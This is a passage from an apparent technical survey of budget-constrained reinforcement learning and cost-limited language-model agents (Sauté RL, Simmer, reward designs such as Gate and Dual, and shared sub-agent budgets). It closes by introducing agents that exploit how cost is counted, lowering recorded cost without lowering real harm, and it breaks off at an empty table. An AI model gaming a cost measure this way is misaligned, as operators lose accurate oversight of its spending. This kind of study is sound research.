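Sootla and colleagues compared Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state and penalizes the agent once that budget is negative, with several methods that enforce the limit only on average. All the agents in this comparison used TRPO, a common training algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. In one task, a robot arm had to move while avoiding an unsafe region, with a budget of 10. In another, from Safety Gym, a simple robot called Point had to get past a large hazard to its goal, with a budget of 20. They fixed the hazard's position because a random layout might have made it impossible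 to stay within the limit on every run.

The table gives the cost per run. The 90th percentile is the cost that 90% of runs did not exceed, and the 99th percentile is the cost that 99% did not exceed.

| Training method | Arm, average | Arm, 90th percentile | Arm, 99th percentile | Point, average | Point, 90th percentile | Point, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
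| Lagrange multiplier | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Multiplier with a PID controller | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| CVaR limit | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté RL | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) builds the cost limit into each policy update instead of using a multiplier. A PID controller adjusts the multiplier according to how large the violation is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

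On the arm task, the basic multiplier agent's average cost was 6.44, well under the limit of 10, but more than a tenth of its runs exceeded the limit. With Sauté RL, 99% of runs had a cost of 9.12 or less. Sauté RL earned the least reward, but all six methods scored within 0.5 of each other, at around −61. These costs were measured during training, and the multiplier methods never stabilized on this task, so fully trained agents might do somewhat better.

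In the Point experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of an agent with no limit. That agent averaged 16.18, already within the average limit of 20, so the multiplier gave the agents trained with it almost no incentive to change. Their high-cost runs, at 52 or more, show how far individual runs can exceed a limit on the average, rather than a failure of the algorithms to enforce that limit.

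Sauté RL did not keep every run within the budget either. On the same task with a car-like robot, its average cost was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was zero. At most 1% of runs therefore had any cost, and those runs must have averaged at least about 22, above the budget of 20.

Average limits can also produce uneven behaviour when only the starting position is random. In another task, the agent balances two linked poles for up to 200 steps with a budget of 40. Holding the lower pole exactly upright has a cost of 0.5 a step, or 100 over a full run. Leaning it 15 degrees to the lower-cost side reduces this to 0.2 a step, or exactly 40 over a full run. The multiplier and CPO agents met the limit on average by keeping cost down from some starting positions and pursuing reward from others. Some of their runs resembled those of an agent with no limit. Sauté RL held runs from every starting position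 to the same budget and had the best overall results.

### Hiding the budget, or changing it

To test how much it helps to track the remaining budget, Sootla and colleagues removed it from the agent's state but kept the penalty for exceeding the budget. Without information about how close it was to the limit, the agent became too cautious on the double-pole task. It left much of its budget unused and performed considerably worse.

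On a simpler task, swinging up a single pole, hiding the remaining budget from the agent made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given moment was about the same in every run, and the agent did not need to see it. Similarly, a clock was enough in the machine example until chance affected the number of uses. A test with too little variety can therefore make the record look unnecessary.

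An agent that sees its remaining budget can also work with a budget it was not trained on, just by the operator changing the starting value. On the double-pole task, agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, although they exceeded the budget in a few runs. Agents whose starting budget varied at random between 5 and 100 during training kept to the limit more reliably.

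A likely reason is that an agent always starting with 60 units sees a nearly empty budget only late in a run, and only in the positions it usually reaches by then. It therefore has little experience of starting a task with 5 units left. Random starting budgets provide that experience without requiring the designer to change the rule for updating the budget.

### Which action was to blame?

Suppose the limit is 2 and an agent takes three actions that each add 1 to its running total. The third action exceeds the limit, but the first may have been the unnecessary one. In a longer run, more of the earlier actions could be responsible, so it is harder for the agent to learn which to avoid.

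In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) argue that a Lagrange multiplier makes this worse. It penalizes expected cost, an average over all runs, so it doesn't single out the runs that broke the limit. Their method adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes only runs that go over. At the step that breaks the limit, the penalty is λ times the total cost so far, and after that it is λ times each further cost. In the example, the penalty is zero for the first two actions and 3λ for the third.

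The penalty still arrives late, but the state now includes the total, which helps the agent link the penalty to the earlier actions that led to it. The agent learns a separate value for each combination of position and total. Once it has learned that a position is worth less with a total of 2 than with a total of 1, its value estimate drops as soon as the total rises, before any penalty arrives.

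The test used an 8-by-8 grid with pits. The agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per step, and 5% of its moves were random. Each pit added between 1 and 1.5 to a separate running total with a limit of 2, so the agent could enter only one pit without exceeding the limit. The short route crossed several pits, and the safe route was much longer.

Two versions of the method met the limit after about 1,000 training runs. An older method estimates future cost to turn the limit on the total into a limit on each decision. It earned more reward but averaged more than twice the permitted cost. Another method of this kind learned more slowly and also exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues blame errors in the cost estimates. Their own agents track their accumulated cost exactly, although one version still estimates future cost when choosing an action.

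Jiang and colleagues also had good results in a simulated highway task, where the cost was the time spent above a set speed in the right-hand lane. For both tasks, they report the average cost over five repetitions of training. The method penalizes individual runs, but these averages don't show how many runs went over the limit.

### How large should the penalty be?

Training needs a finite penalty, so the designer has to choose its size. If an action earns a reward of 5 and has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget, a penalty of 200 is too small to deter the agent from taking it, because the expected penalty is only 2. The penalty would have to be above 500.

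Jiang and colleagues prove a general bound. Let G be the extra reward available from ignoring the limit, meaning the best possible reward without it minus the best possible reward when every run obeys it. The agent could always choose the policy that never goes over and pay no penalty, so the best policy never accepts an expected penalty larger than G. A run that goes over pays at least λd, where d is the budget. The share of runs that go over is therefore at most

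G/(λd)

If G = 20 and d = 2, λ = 200 keeps this share at or below 5%. A designer rarely knows G in advance, and the bound assumes the agent finds the best policy. In the grid with pits, much smaller λ values of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 had about the same effect as no penalty. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may need tuning for each new environment.

A very large penalty causes a different problem. Sootla and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 100,000 per step on the double-pole task. Even at 0, the agent had a reason to stay within the budget, because it received no reward for the rest of the run after exceeding it. The average reward was about 75 at a penalty of 0, 84 at 1,000 and 76 at 100,000. At every setting, at least 95% of runs stayed within the budget, but penalties of 10,000 and above led to more runs with unusually high costs or low rewards. Sootla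 and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because the agent has to learn values on the scale of the penalty and on the scale of the ordinary reward, which is between 0 and 1 per step.

### Violations during training

None of these methods stops an agent from exceeding its budget while it learns. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, tried to reduce these overruns by starting with a strict budget and loosening it during training. Their method, Simmer, relies on their observation that agents with smaller budgets had smaller bursts of cost early in training.

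The simplest version sets the budget by a fixed schedule. Two others also adjust it in response to the agent's behavior. In one, a controller raises the budget when recent costs are below the schedule and cuts it when they are above. In the other, a small second learner raises, holds or lowers the budget after each round of training. It gets the most reward for lowering the budget when costs are too high and for raising it when they are well below the limit.

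On the single-pole task, both reactive versions reduced the number of runs that exceeded the limit, apart from an early burst. The controller did better than the second learner, but the designer had to give it a sensible schedule. On the standard Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and combined this with the PID-controlled multiplier. The agents earned about as much reward as agents trained with a budget of 25 throughout and generally had lower costs, both at the end of training and over the whole of it.

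Achieving the lower cost takes more training, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies for different budgets. Results also varied between repetitions. When the Point robot had to push a box, some agents ended with a reward of 15 and others with 5. The early burst of violations shrank but did not disappear, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to remove it without assuming more about the environment. The burst is harmless in simulation, but it may be the main objection to training an agent on patients or public roads.

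### Does an average limit need the record too?

Based on the Simmer experiments, Sootla and colleagues also claim that agents with an average limit often need the remaining budget in their state. In their example, two routes through a hazard cross in the middle. Suppose the budget is 10 units, the green route uses 8 before the crossing and 2 after it, and the blue route uses 2 and then 8. Either route is acceptable, but a robot that switches from green to blue uses 16, so at the crossing it needs to know which route it took to get there.

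That argument holds for a limit on every run but not for a limit on the average across runs. A robot that arrives by either route equally often and picks an exit at random incurs a total penalty of 16, 10, 10 or 4, which averages exactly 10. This fits Efroni and colleagues' formulation, in which an average limit requires no running total.

The experiments support a weaker claim, that the record makes training easier. On the single-pole task, multiplier agents that saw their remaining budget almost never exceeded the average limit, while those that didn't see it had trouble settling on a policy. Both groups used the same default settings, and Sootla and colleagues concede that tuning would have helped the agents without the record. On a Safety Gym task with a fixed hazard, the record also made training steadier and the resulting agents safer, in three repetitions. They attribute this to costs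 being rare in these tasks. An agent without the record gets information about the limit only after a run ends, while one that sees its remaining budget can tell at every step how close it is.

### Inferring a rule from labelled runs

In many real settings, people can't quantify how unsafe each action is, but they can recognise that a whole run was unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) train an agent from labels that mark whole runs as safe or unsafe. The agent isn't given the safety rule, which depends on history.

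They first train a recurrent neural network, which reads a run one step at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far. At each step, the network uses this summary to estimate the probability that the step is safe. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that the whole run is safe. For example, three steps rated 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1 give a probability of about 0.1. Since only whole runs and segments of runs have labels, training has to work out which steps made a run unsafe. This is the same problem of delayed blame, which the network addresses through its estimate for each step.

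The agent then learns to earn reward while keeping at least 90% of its runs safe. Its policy takes as input the ordinary state and the network's summary, which acts as a running record that nobody designed by hand.

Low and Kumar tested nine tasks. In some, simulated walking robots had to keep their average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold. In others, set in Bullet Safety Gym, a successor to Safety Gym, agents could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, the researchers collected about 400,000 runs from an agent with no limit, and a script labelled each run by the true rule. Networks trained on these labels classified 97 to 99% of runs correctly. Low and Kumar then judged the agents by the true rule, a stricter test than using the networks' classifications, and repeated each experiment ten times.

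The agents with the summary learned safe policies that still earned good rewards. Agents without it performed decently in almost all the tasks, but did worse than those with it in three, including two of the walking-robot tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that the current state often gives some information about the history. For instance, a robot that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while.

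The present state gives a good hint about the relevant history because the rules cover only the last 20 to 50 steps. The hint would be much weaker for a limit on lifetime dose, since a patient's present condition may reveal little about treatment ten years ago. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a short record, but not whether it could learn a long one.

The way the agent measured safety mattered more than the summary did. Suppose the network's estimated probability of being safe is 100% for nine runs and 1% for a tenth. The ordinary average is 90.1%, which meets the target. Low and Kumar instead average the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to 63%, so the multiplier rises. Whenever this stricter measure meets the target, the ordinary average does too. Agents trained with the ordinary average missed the target in all the walking-robot and Bullet Safety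 Gym tasks because the multiplier stayed too low.

These tests avoided two difficulties that a real project would face. People would sometimes make labelling mistakes, which the script never did. The 400,000 training runs also came from an agent that was free to break the rule, so someone would have to tolerate such violations or find existing records of them.

### Inferring a rule from an expert

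Labels on unsafe runs are unnecessary if an expert can demonstrate safe ones. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and a set of expert runs. If an action would earn more reward but the expert avoids it, the expert is probably obeying a rule. Their method repeats three steps:

1. It trains an agent on the reward, subject to the current estimate of what is forbidden.
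2. It compares the agent's runs with the expert's.
3. It adjusts a neural network so that actions the agent takes and the expert avoids count as forbidden.

An extra term in the training keeps the number of prohibitions small.

One test, LapGridWorld, is a rectangular track on which the agent should drive clockwise. The agent receives a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent that only maximises reward moves back and forth onto one of these tiles and earns more than the expert, who drives around the track. With the learned prohibitions, the agent matched the expert.

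A ban on anticlockwise moves stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Although the problem is repetition, the ban depends only on the current position and action, not on the agent's history. Anwar and colleagues restrict their method to rules of this kind, and to absolute prohibitions with no budget.

The method would fail if the rule were a budget. Suppose an expert uses the machine from the earlier example three times and then stops, and the state contains no count. The expert has then both used the machine and declined it in the same state. Forbidding the machine would contradict the expert's first three uses, but if the method permits it, the agent will use it at every step. Adding the count to the state would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know what to count, which is part of the rule the method was supposed to find.

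For rules that don't depend on history, the learned prohibitions can carry over to other agents. Anwar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to avoid a region, then applied the same prohibitions to a simpler robot and to one with two disabled legs. Both reached the expert's level. Two other methods, one of which had done equally well in the earlier tests, learned prohibitions so broad that the new robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule.

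### Inferring a rule from rewards

An agent can also experiment to find out how its rewards depend on the past. Rens and colleagues use the L* algorithm to learn a Mealy machine that reproduces the rewards. In one of their three small grid worlds, the agent finds a treasure map, buys equipment or hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller. Each step earns a reward only if the previous steps are complete. The agent knows how its moves affect its position but not how the rewards work.

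The agent answers L* queries about sequences of events by planning the moves most likely to produce each sequence. The designer can also specify a reward level that should be achievable. If the current machine predicts a lower reward, the agent explores at random until it finds a mistake in the machine.

The method learned the correct machine in all three worlds. It took an average of 835 questions about sequences in the treasure world and 6,060 in an office where a robot delivers mail and doughnuts on request. The learned machine for the office was smaller than the one the researchers wrote, because L* always finds the smallest machine that fits.

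Rens and colleagues compared the new method with a deep Q-network, a standard neural-network agent, which also received a count of each type of past event. The new method earned significantly more reward. This is weak evidence about budgets, because the tasks depend on the order of events, which counts don't preserve. To stay within a limit on a total, a count is exactly what an agent needs. The researchers also describe the network as a reasonable baseline that they did not try to perfect.

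Budgets are hard for L* to learn because the number of questions it may need grows with the square of the number of machine states. For a machine that counts up to 5,000 requests, that square is about 25 million. An agent that already knows the rule concerns a total could search for the threshold directly, which would be far quicker.

Gaon and Brafman also tried an alternative that learns from stored runs instead of asking for particular sequences. It arranges the runs in a tree where runs with the same beginning share a branch, then merges points that no recorded outcome distinguishes. Merging lets the automaton classify sequences that the agent has never seen, but a wrong merge early can distort everything that follows. Their convergence proof covers only the versions with L*.

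Another drawback of learning by experiment is that the agent has to incur a penalty to confirm it, such as by using the machine a fourth time to confirm that a fourth use brings a penalty of 10. Rens and colleagues describe learning such rules safely as an open challenge. Their method also assumes that the agent can reset the environment to its starting state at any time. This is easy in a simulated office, but a doctor can't reset a patient's lifetime dose to zero to try a different sequence of treatments.

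## Do language-model agents keep to a running budget?

At each turn, a language-model agent reads a transcript of the task so far, writes some reasoning, and then either calls a tool, such as a web search, or gives its final answer. The robots in the previous section had no record of past costs unless a designer added one to their state. A language-model agent can usually read its earlier actions in the transcript, and its operator can state the budget and the amount remaining in plain words. The question is whether the agent acts on this information.

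An agent can overspend, or it can stay within its budget by giving up on tasks it could have finished within that budget. The studies below therefore have to measure both spending and success.

### Telling the agent what it has spent

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents 765 tasks that required online tools. Each task had a budget of 50 and offered 20 tools, priced at random between 5 and 50 per call. Two calls at the average price would exceed the budget.

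Two models overspent less often when researchers told them the prices and their spending so far, but neither kept to its budget reliably. An agent using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, overspent on 65.5% of tasks without any price information and on 32.8% with prices and a running total. For GPT-5 nano, which reasons at more length before acting, the rate fell from 75.3% to 12.4%. Many of the overruns came from repeated retries and fruitless searches. The researchers made up the prices and set tight budgets, so these rates may not carry over to real workloads.

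Agents can also leave much of a budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested search agents whose runs stopped automatically at the budget limit. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 web pages per question. On a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, it averaged 14 searches per question and got 12.6% right.

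The researchers then added a tracker, which gave the agent brief advice at the start and reported the calls used and remaining after every tool response. Accuracy rose to 14.6%. With 10 searches and 10 page visits, the agent got 12.8% right with the tracker and 10.3% without it. With the tracker, it did about as well as the original agent with ten times the allowance, and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. The tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of search questions, but only by 1 to 2.6 percentage points, and some of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

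### Does a larger budget change the agent's choices?

An agent that uses its budget well should buy an expensive tool when the task needs it and the budget allows it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fixed price list. A keyword search in local documents cost 18, reading a document 22, a web search 70, and a longer investigation with a "deep research" tool 260.

In 72 of the tasks, the budget was 90 and cheap evidence was enough. An agent using Anthropic's Sonnet exceeded the budget in 74% of these tasks, and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded it in 99%. The budget left little room for error. In one task, a scripted solution used 82, while one web search and one document would use 92.

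Another 115 tasks required deep research, and the full route to the answer used about 322 units of budget. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units for these tasks. It used deep research in none of the 115 runs at the lowest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the highest. In most runs it called no tools. It used the least budget on average of the three models, but it solved only 3.9% of all benchmark tasks within budget.

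With a larger budget, Gemini used deep research more often on tasks that didn't need it. On tasks it could solve with evidence that used little of the budget, it used deep research in 1.4% of runs with a budget of 90 and in 19.4% with a budget of 480. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish between staying under a budget and using it to decide what to do.

These results come from one run per task at each budget. The way the agents called tools may also have held them back. Agents that worked through files and a command line solved 54 to 65% of the same tasks, but the researchers could not tell which priced actions they chose.

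### Forecasting what is left to pay

Knowing its remaining budget helps an agent little if it cannot estimate how much of it the rest of the task will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering search questions, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

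The researchers first recorded each agent working without a limit. They then showed the same model the beginning of a recorded run and asked how much it would still cost to finish. The model could give a range or declare that success within the budget was impossible. For a successful run with true remaining cost R, a range that contained R scored

1 − (width of the range)/R

with a minimum of zero. A range that missed R also scored zero. If 1,000 tokens remained, for example, the range 800 to 1,100 would score 0.7 and the range 300 to 900 would score nothing. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

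Models that completed more tasks were not much better at forecasting. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they describe it in one place as applying to the accuracy of the ranges and in another as applying to predictions of success. On the search questions, Opus solved more tasks than Sonnet (75.8% versus 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% of the time versus 36.5%).

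The forecasts were also too optimistic. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and environment. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Even so, the forecasts were informative. Stopping each run at the first forecast that success was impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. These figures come from recorded runs, and an agent that made such forecasts while working would also use tokens on them.

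Training on worked examples from the box-pushing puzzle raised a small model's accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted ranges for budget use contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both worked examples and reinforcement learning. Teaching a model to recognise a hopeless run therefore seems easier than teaching it to estimate how much of the budget a promising run will use.

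None of the prompting or forecasting studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so current agents may well do better.

### Training with a stated budget

Lamb and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to work within budgets. The agents were the 4-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.5. Most of the experiments used AppWorld, a simulation where an agent runs errands by writing short programs that send requests (API calls) to apps, such as music and payment apps.

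A separate agent was trained for each of three budgets. Each block of code the agent ran used 1 unit of the step budget, each API call used 1 unit of the API budget, and all the text the agent generated, including its reasoning, counted against the token budget.

The agent reads its total budget at the start of a run. After every turn, the environment subtracts what the agent spent and adds a line of text stating how much is left. Each training run used one of six budgets, chosen at random. For the larger model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. The researchers based these values on how much an agent trained on task success alone spent. That agent finished within the tightest budget in about 1% of runs.

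They measured two things at each budget b:

- Utility is the share of runs that solve the task at a total cost of b or less.
- Compliance is the share of runs that end at a total cost of b or less, whether or not they solve the task, when nothing outside the agent cuts them off.

Compliance measures how often an agent stops within its budget on its own, and utility measures what an operator gets by cutting off every run at the budget. An agent that quits immediately would have nearly perfect compliance but no utility.

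### Five ways to reward a run

Let R be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it fails, and let x be the total cost divided by the budget, so that x is above 1 when the agent overspends. Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-related rewards, including these five:

- Trunc ends the run before any action that would exceed the budget and pays R for the work done by then.
- Gate lets the run continue, but pays R only if x ≤ 1 and otherwise pays 0.
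- Gate-Neg pays R if x ≤ 1 and −1 if x > 1.
- Sigmoid-Gate pays R + 1 − 2σ(2 max(x − 1, 0)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}).
- Dual pays R if x ≤ 1, and R − ½ min(x − 1, 1) − Λ_b if x > 1.

In Sigmoid-Gate, σ(0) is ½, so the penalty is zero up to the budget. It then grows smoothly towards 1 as the overspending increases.

Dual combines a penalty that depends on the size of the overrun with a second penalty, Λ_b, that is the same for any overrun. Λ_b is a Lagrange multiplier with a separate value for each budget, which avoids the pooling problem described earlier. It starts at zero, adjusts towards a target of at most 5% of runs going over budget, and never exceeds ½. This cap keeps the two penalties from exceeding 1 in total, so solving a task over budget never scores less than failing within budget.

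The table gives the rewards for a budget of 20 steps, with Λ_b set to 0.3 as an example. Under Trunc, the runs that would have taken 30 or 40 steps end by step 20 with the task unsolved.

| Outcome | Trunc | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 18 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed in 18 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved in 30 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
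| Failed in 30 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.55 |
| Solved in 40 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Failed in 40 steps | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.76 | −0.80 |

Gate and Gate-Neg lead to different behaviour near the limit. Suppose an agent that continues will finish within budget with probability p and exceed it otherwise. Under Gate, continuing is worth p on average and giving up is worth 0, so the agent should always continue. Under Gate-Neg, continuing is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the agent should give up whenever p is below one half. Gate-Neg therefore keeps more runs within budget, but the agent also abandons some that would have succeeded.

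### What the training achieved

Before this training, the larger agent solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one solved 19%. Both could read their remaining budget at every turn. Training on task success alone improved these results, but the agents then spent roughly the same amount whatever their budget.

The better budget-related rewards increased utility and compliance. The agents generally used more steps and tokens when they had a larger budget or a harder task. On AppWorld, this also held for budgets they had not trained on, and the agents with step budgets kept their advantage on harder tasks and on a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

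Lamb and colleagues compared the rewards by measuring how far each fell short of the highest utility that any of them reached at the same budget. The table averages that gap over eight experiments, which cover both model sizes and include a simple grid world called BabyAI.

| Reward | Average gap, in percentage points | Share of budgets where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% |
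| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% |

Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, as the calculation above would suggest, but it reduced utility somewhat. No reward produced perfect compliance at every budget.

The top three rewards are too close to rank with confidence, because most of the results come from a single training run per reward and setting. When the researchers repeated the training for two rewards in one setting, the results varied by a few percentage points for Sigmoid-Gate and, at intermediate budgets, by about ten for a reward with only a linear penalty. Gate's good result is still notable because Gate has no settings to tune and its only penalty is withholding the reward.

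### Why overspending in training helps

Gate and Trunc both reward only success within the budget. Gate did better because the two differ in what the agent can learn from a run that goes over budget.

For each task and budget, the agent makes eight attempts. The training algorithm subtracts their average reward from the reward of each, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose two attempts succeed within the budget and six would exceed it. Under either reward the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score 0.75 and the others −0.25.

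With Trunc, the six unsuccessful attempts stop at the limit, whereas with Gate they also include everything the agent did after its budget ran out, and training makes those actions less likely too. An agent trained with Trunc never has to act with an exhausted budget, so its perfect compliance during training doesn't show whether it would stop without a cutoff. Training is faster with Trunc, though, because it skips the steps after the limit.

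The agent learns nothing from either reward when all eight attempts overspend, because every attempt then scores zero. This is likely early in training and when the budget is tight. With Sigmoid-Gate, the agent can still learn from such a group. Suppose the budget is 20 steps and all eight attempts take 30, but two of them solve the task. The successful attempts get a reward of 0.54 and the failures get −0.46. After subtracting the average, these again become 0.75 and −0.25. The agent learns how to solve the task, and can learn to do it faster later.

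If all eight attempts exceed the budget and fail, Dual can still reward smaller overruns. Its fixed penalty is the same for every attempt, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but its other penalty is smaller for an attempt of 30 steps than for one of 40. Lamb and colleagues also tested a reward with only a learned fixed penalty, and its average gap was 7.46 points.

Overspending was harmless here because the apps were simulated, but a company that trained an agent on paid services would pay for every overrun.

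### Packing more calls into each step

An agent with a step budget can save steps by doing more in each one. The prompt included the rule that a whole block of code counts as one step, and advice to combine API calls that did not depend on each other's results.

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual followed this advice more closely when steps were scarce. In runs that ended within budget, the larger agents made about 1.9 API calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained on task success alone received the same advice but made only about one call per step at every budget.

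The training therefore seems to have given the agents a reason to use the advice. Lamb and colleagues did not train any agents without the advice, so it is unclear whether the agents would have discovered batching on their own.

In BabyAI, a batch of several moves counts as one turn, but the agent sees nothing new until the whole batch has finished. One agent with a budget of seven turns planned a trip of seven moves, sent it as one batch and completed the task in four turns. A mistake in the plan could have wasted the turn used for that batch.

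Whether batching saves anything depends on why the operator limits steps. The model runs fewer times, but the apps still handle the same number of requests, which a step budget does not count. Under an API budget, batching saves nothing, and the agents were told this in the prompt. The number of API calls they made under that budget depended mainly on how hard the task was and changed little with the budget.

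### Overruns in deployed systems

In real deployments, overspending often has causes outside the model's judgement. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026 from public GitHub reports on 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

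To classify causes, Khan also included 47 related entries, mostly requests for budget controls and cases where developers acknowledged that controls were missing or broken. Of the resulting 110 entries, 27 involved repeated retries and 22 involved costs that users could not see properly. Another 13 involved prompts or transcripts that kept growing, 12 involved a missing budget control, and 11 involved work passed to several sub-agents. These counts are approximate, because when a second person sorted the entries independently, agreement on the causes was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

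The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly for having budget options or reports of overspending, and included only established projects with public discussions in English. Khan then looked at 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related search terms and found possible cases in 12 of them. This supports the view that the problem recurs across projects, although only one person classified those cases.

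### When sub-agents share a budget

An agent can divide a task among several sub-agents that work at the same time and spend from the same budget. Khan tested this with three sub-agents and a shared budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a US cent. Each sub-agent made one call, with an estimated cost of 31 and an actual cost of 23. They overspent in all 30 runs, for the following reason:

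1. The first sub-agent checks the shared record, which shows no spending. Its estimate of 31 fits within 60, so it starts its call.
2. While it waits for the reply, the other two check the same record. It still shows no spending, so they start their calls too.
3. All three calls finish, and each sub-agent adds 23 to the record. The total is 69.

Each sub-agent followed the rule correctly but used an out-of-date record, so a better-behaved model would have made no difference. The test settings made the model's output almost identical each time, so 30 overruns in 30 runs is better evidence of how the fault works than of how often it would happen elsewhere.

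Khan fixed the fault by having each sub-agent reserve its estimated cost before starting a call and locking the record so that only one could reserve at a time. The first sub-agent reserved 31. A second reservation would have brought the total to 62, so the program refused it. Only one call went ahead in each run, and none of the 30 runs overspent. A refused sub-agent could have run later, because the first call's actual cost of 23 plus a new reservation of 31 would total only 54.

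Another solution is to split the budget in advance. With 60 units, each of the three sub-agents received 20, which was less than the estimated cost of a call, so none of them could start. With 100 units, each received 33, and all three finished, spending 69 in total. Splitting prevents this kind of overrun without a shared counter, but it can leave money unused in shares that are too small to spend.

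### Learned restraint and external caps

A cap outside the agent can enforce a spending limit that the model would sometimes break, but only if it tracks cost and is checked before each call. Khan tested five existing controls on a task with repeated retries and a cap of 2 cents, and all five let spending exceed the cap in every one of 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps or turns instead of the cost. The other two checked the cost only after each call, when the money had already been spent. A program that reserved an estimated maximum cost before each call never exceeded the cap.

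Khan's default estimates were typically four to six times the actual cost, so reserving the estimated amount could make the program refuse calls that would have fitted the budget. In one test with a cap of 5 cents, it allowed only 22 of 40 tasks, although it had spent only about 4 cents. Estimates can also be too low for models with billed hidden reasoning, since the usual limit on answer length may not cover it. Khan recommends first using the provider's own limit on reasoning for these models.

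A cap also doesn't determine how the agent should spend its budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues designed a controller, INTENT, that does some of this planning for the agent. Before each tool call, it simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call would work, then divides each call's price by its estimated chance of success. For example, a call that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20, because the agent will need two attempts on average. If the adjusted total exceeds the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan so that it can choose something else.

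With GPT-4.1 mini, this approach solved 63.8% of tasks and never overspent. A simpler method, which abandoned any line of search that would exceed the budget, solved 44.9%, also without overspending. The agent that only received cost information solved 30.9%. INTENT's planning used about 1.7 times as many tokens as an agent with no budget control, so it is most useful when tool calls are expensive compared with tokens.

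Training can also help agents use a capped budget better. The untrained 9-billion-parameter agent's 37% success rate already counts only tasks solved within the limit, so adding a cap would not have raised it. Budget-aware training did raise it, but the trained agents still sometimes exceeded the limit, so Lamb and colleagues say a strict budget also needs a cutoff.

If a small overrun, such as a few extra cents on a long task, does little harm, an operator might rely on the trained agent alone. When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg overspent, they generally did so by comparatively small amounts. If the limit is strict, the operator needs a cap that is checked before each action, and how well the agent limits its own spending mainly determines how much useful work it finishes before reaching the cap.

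## How do agents exploit the way a cost is counted?

Most of the overruns in the previous section were easy to see because the recorded cost went over the limit. An agent can also exploit the way a cost is counted, by lowering the recorded cost without lowering the harm that the cost was meant to measure.

Suppose a website limits each program to 100 requests a minute because heavy traffic overloads its server. A program might respond in any of these ways:

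| What the program does | Recorded requests | Load on the server | Type of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
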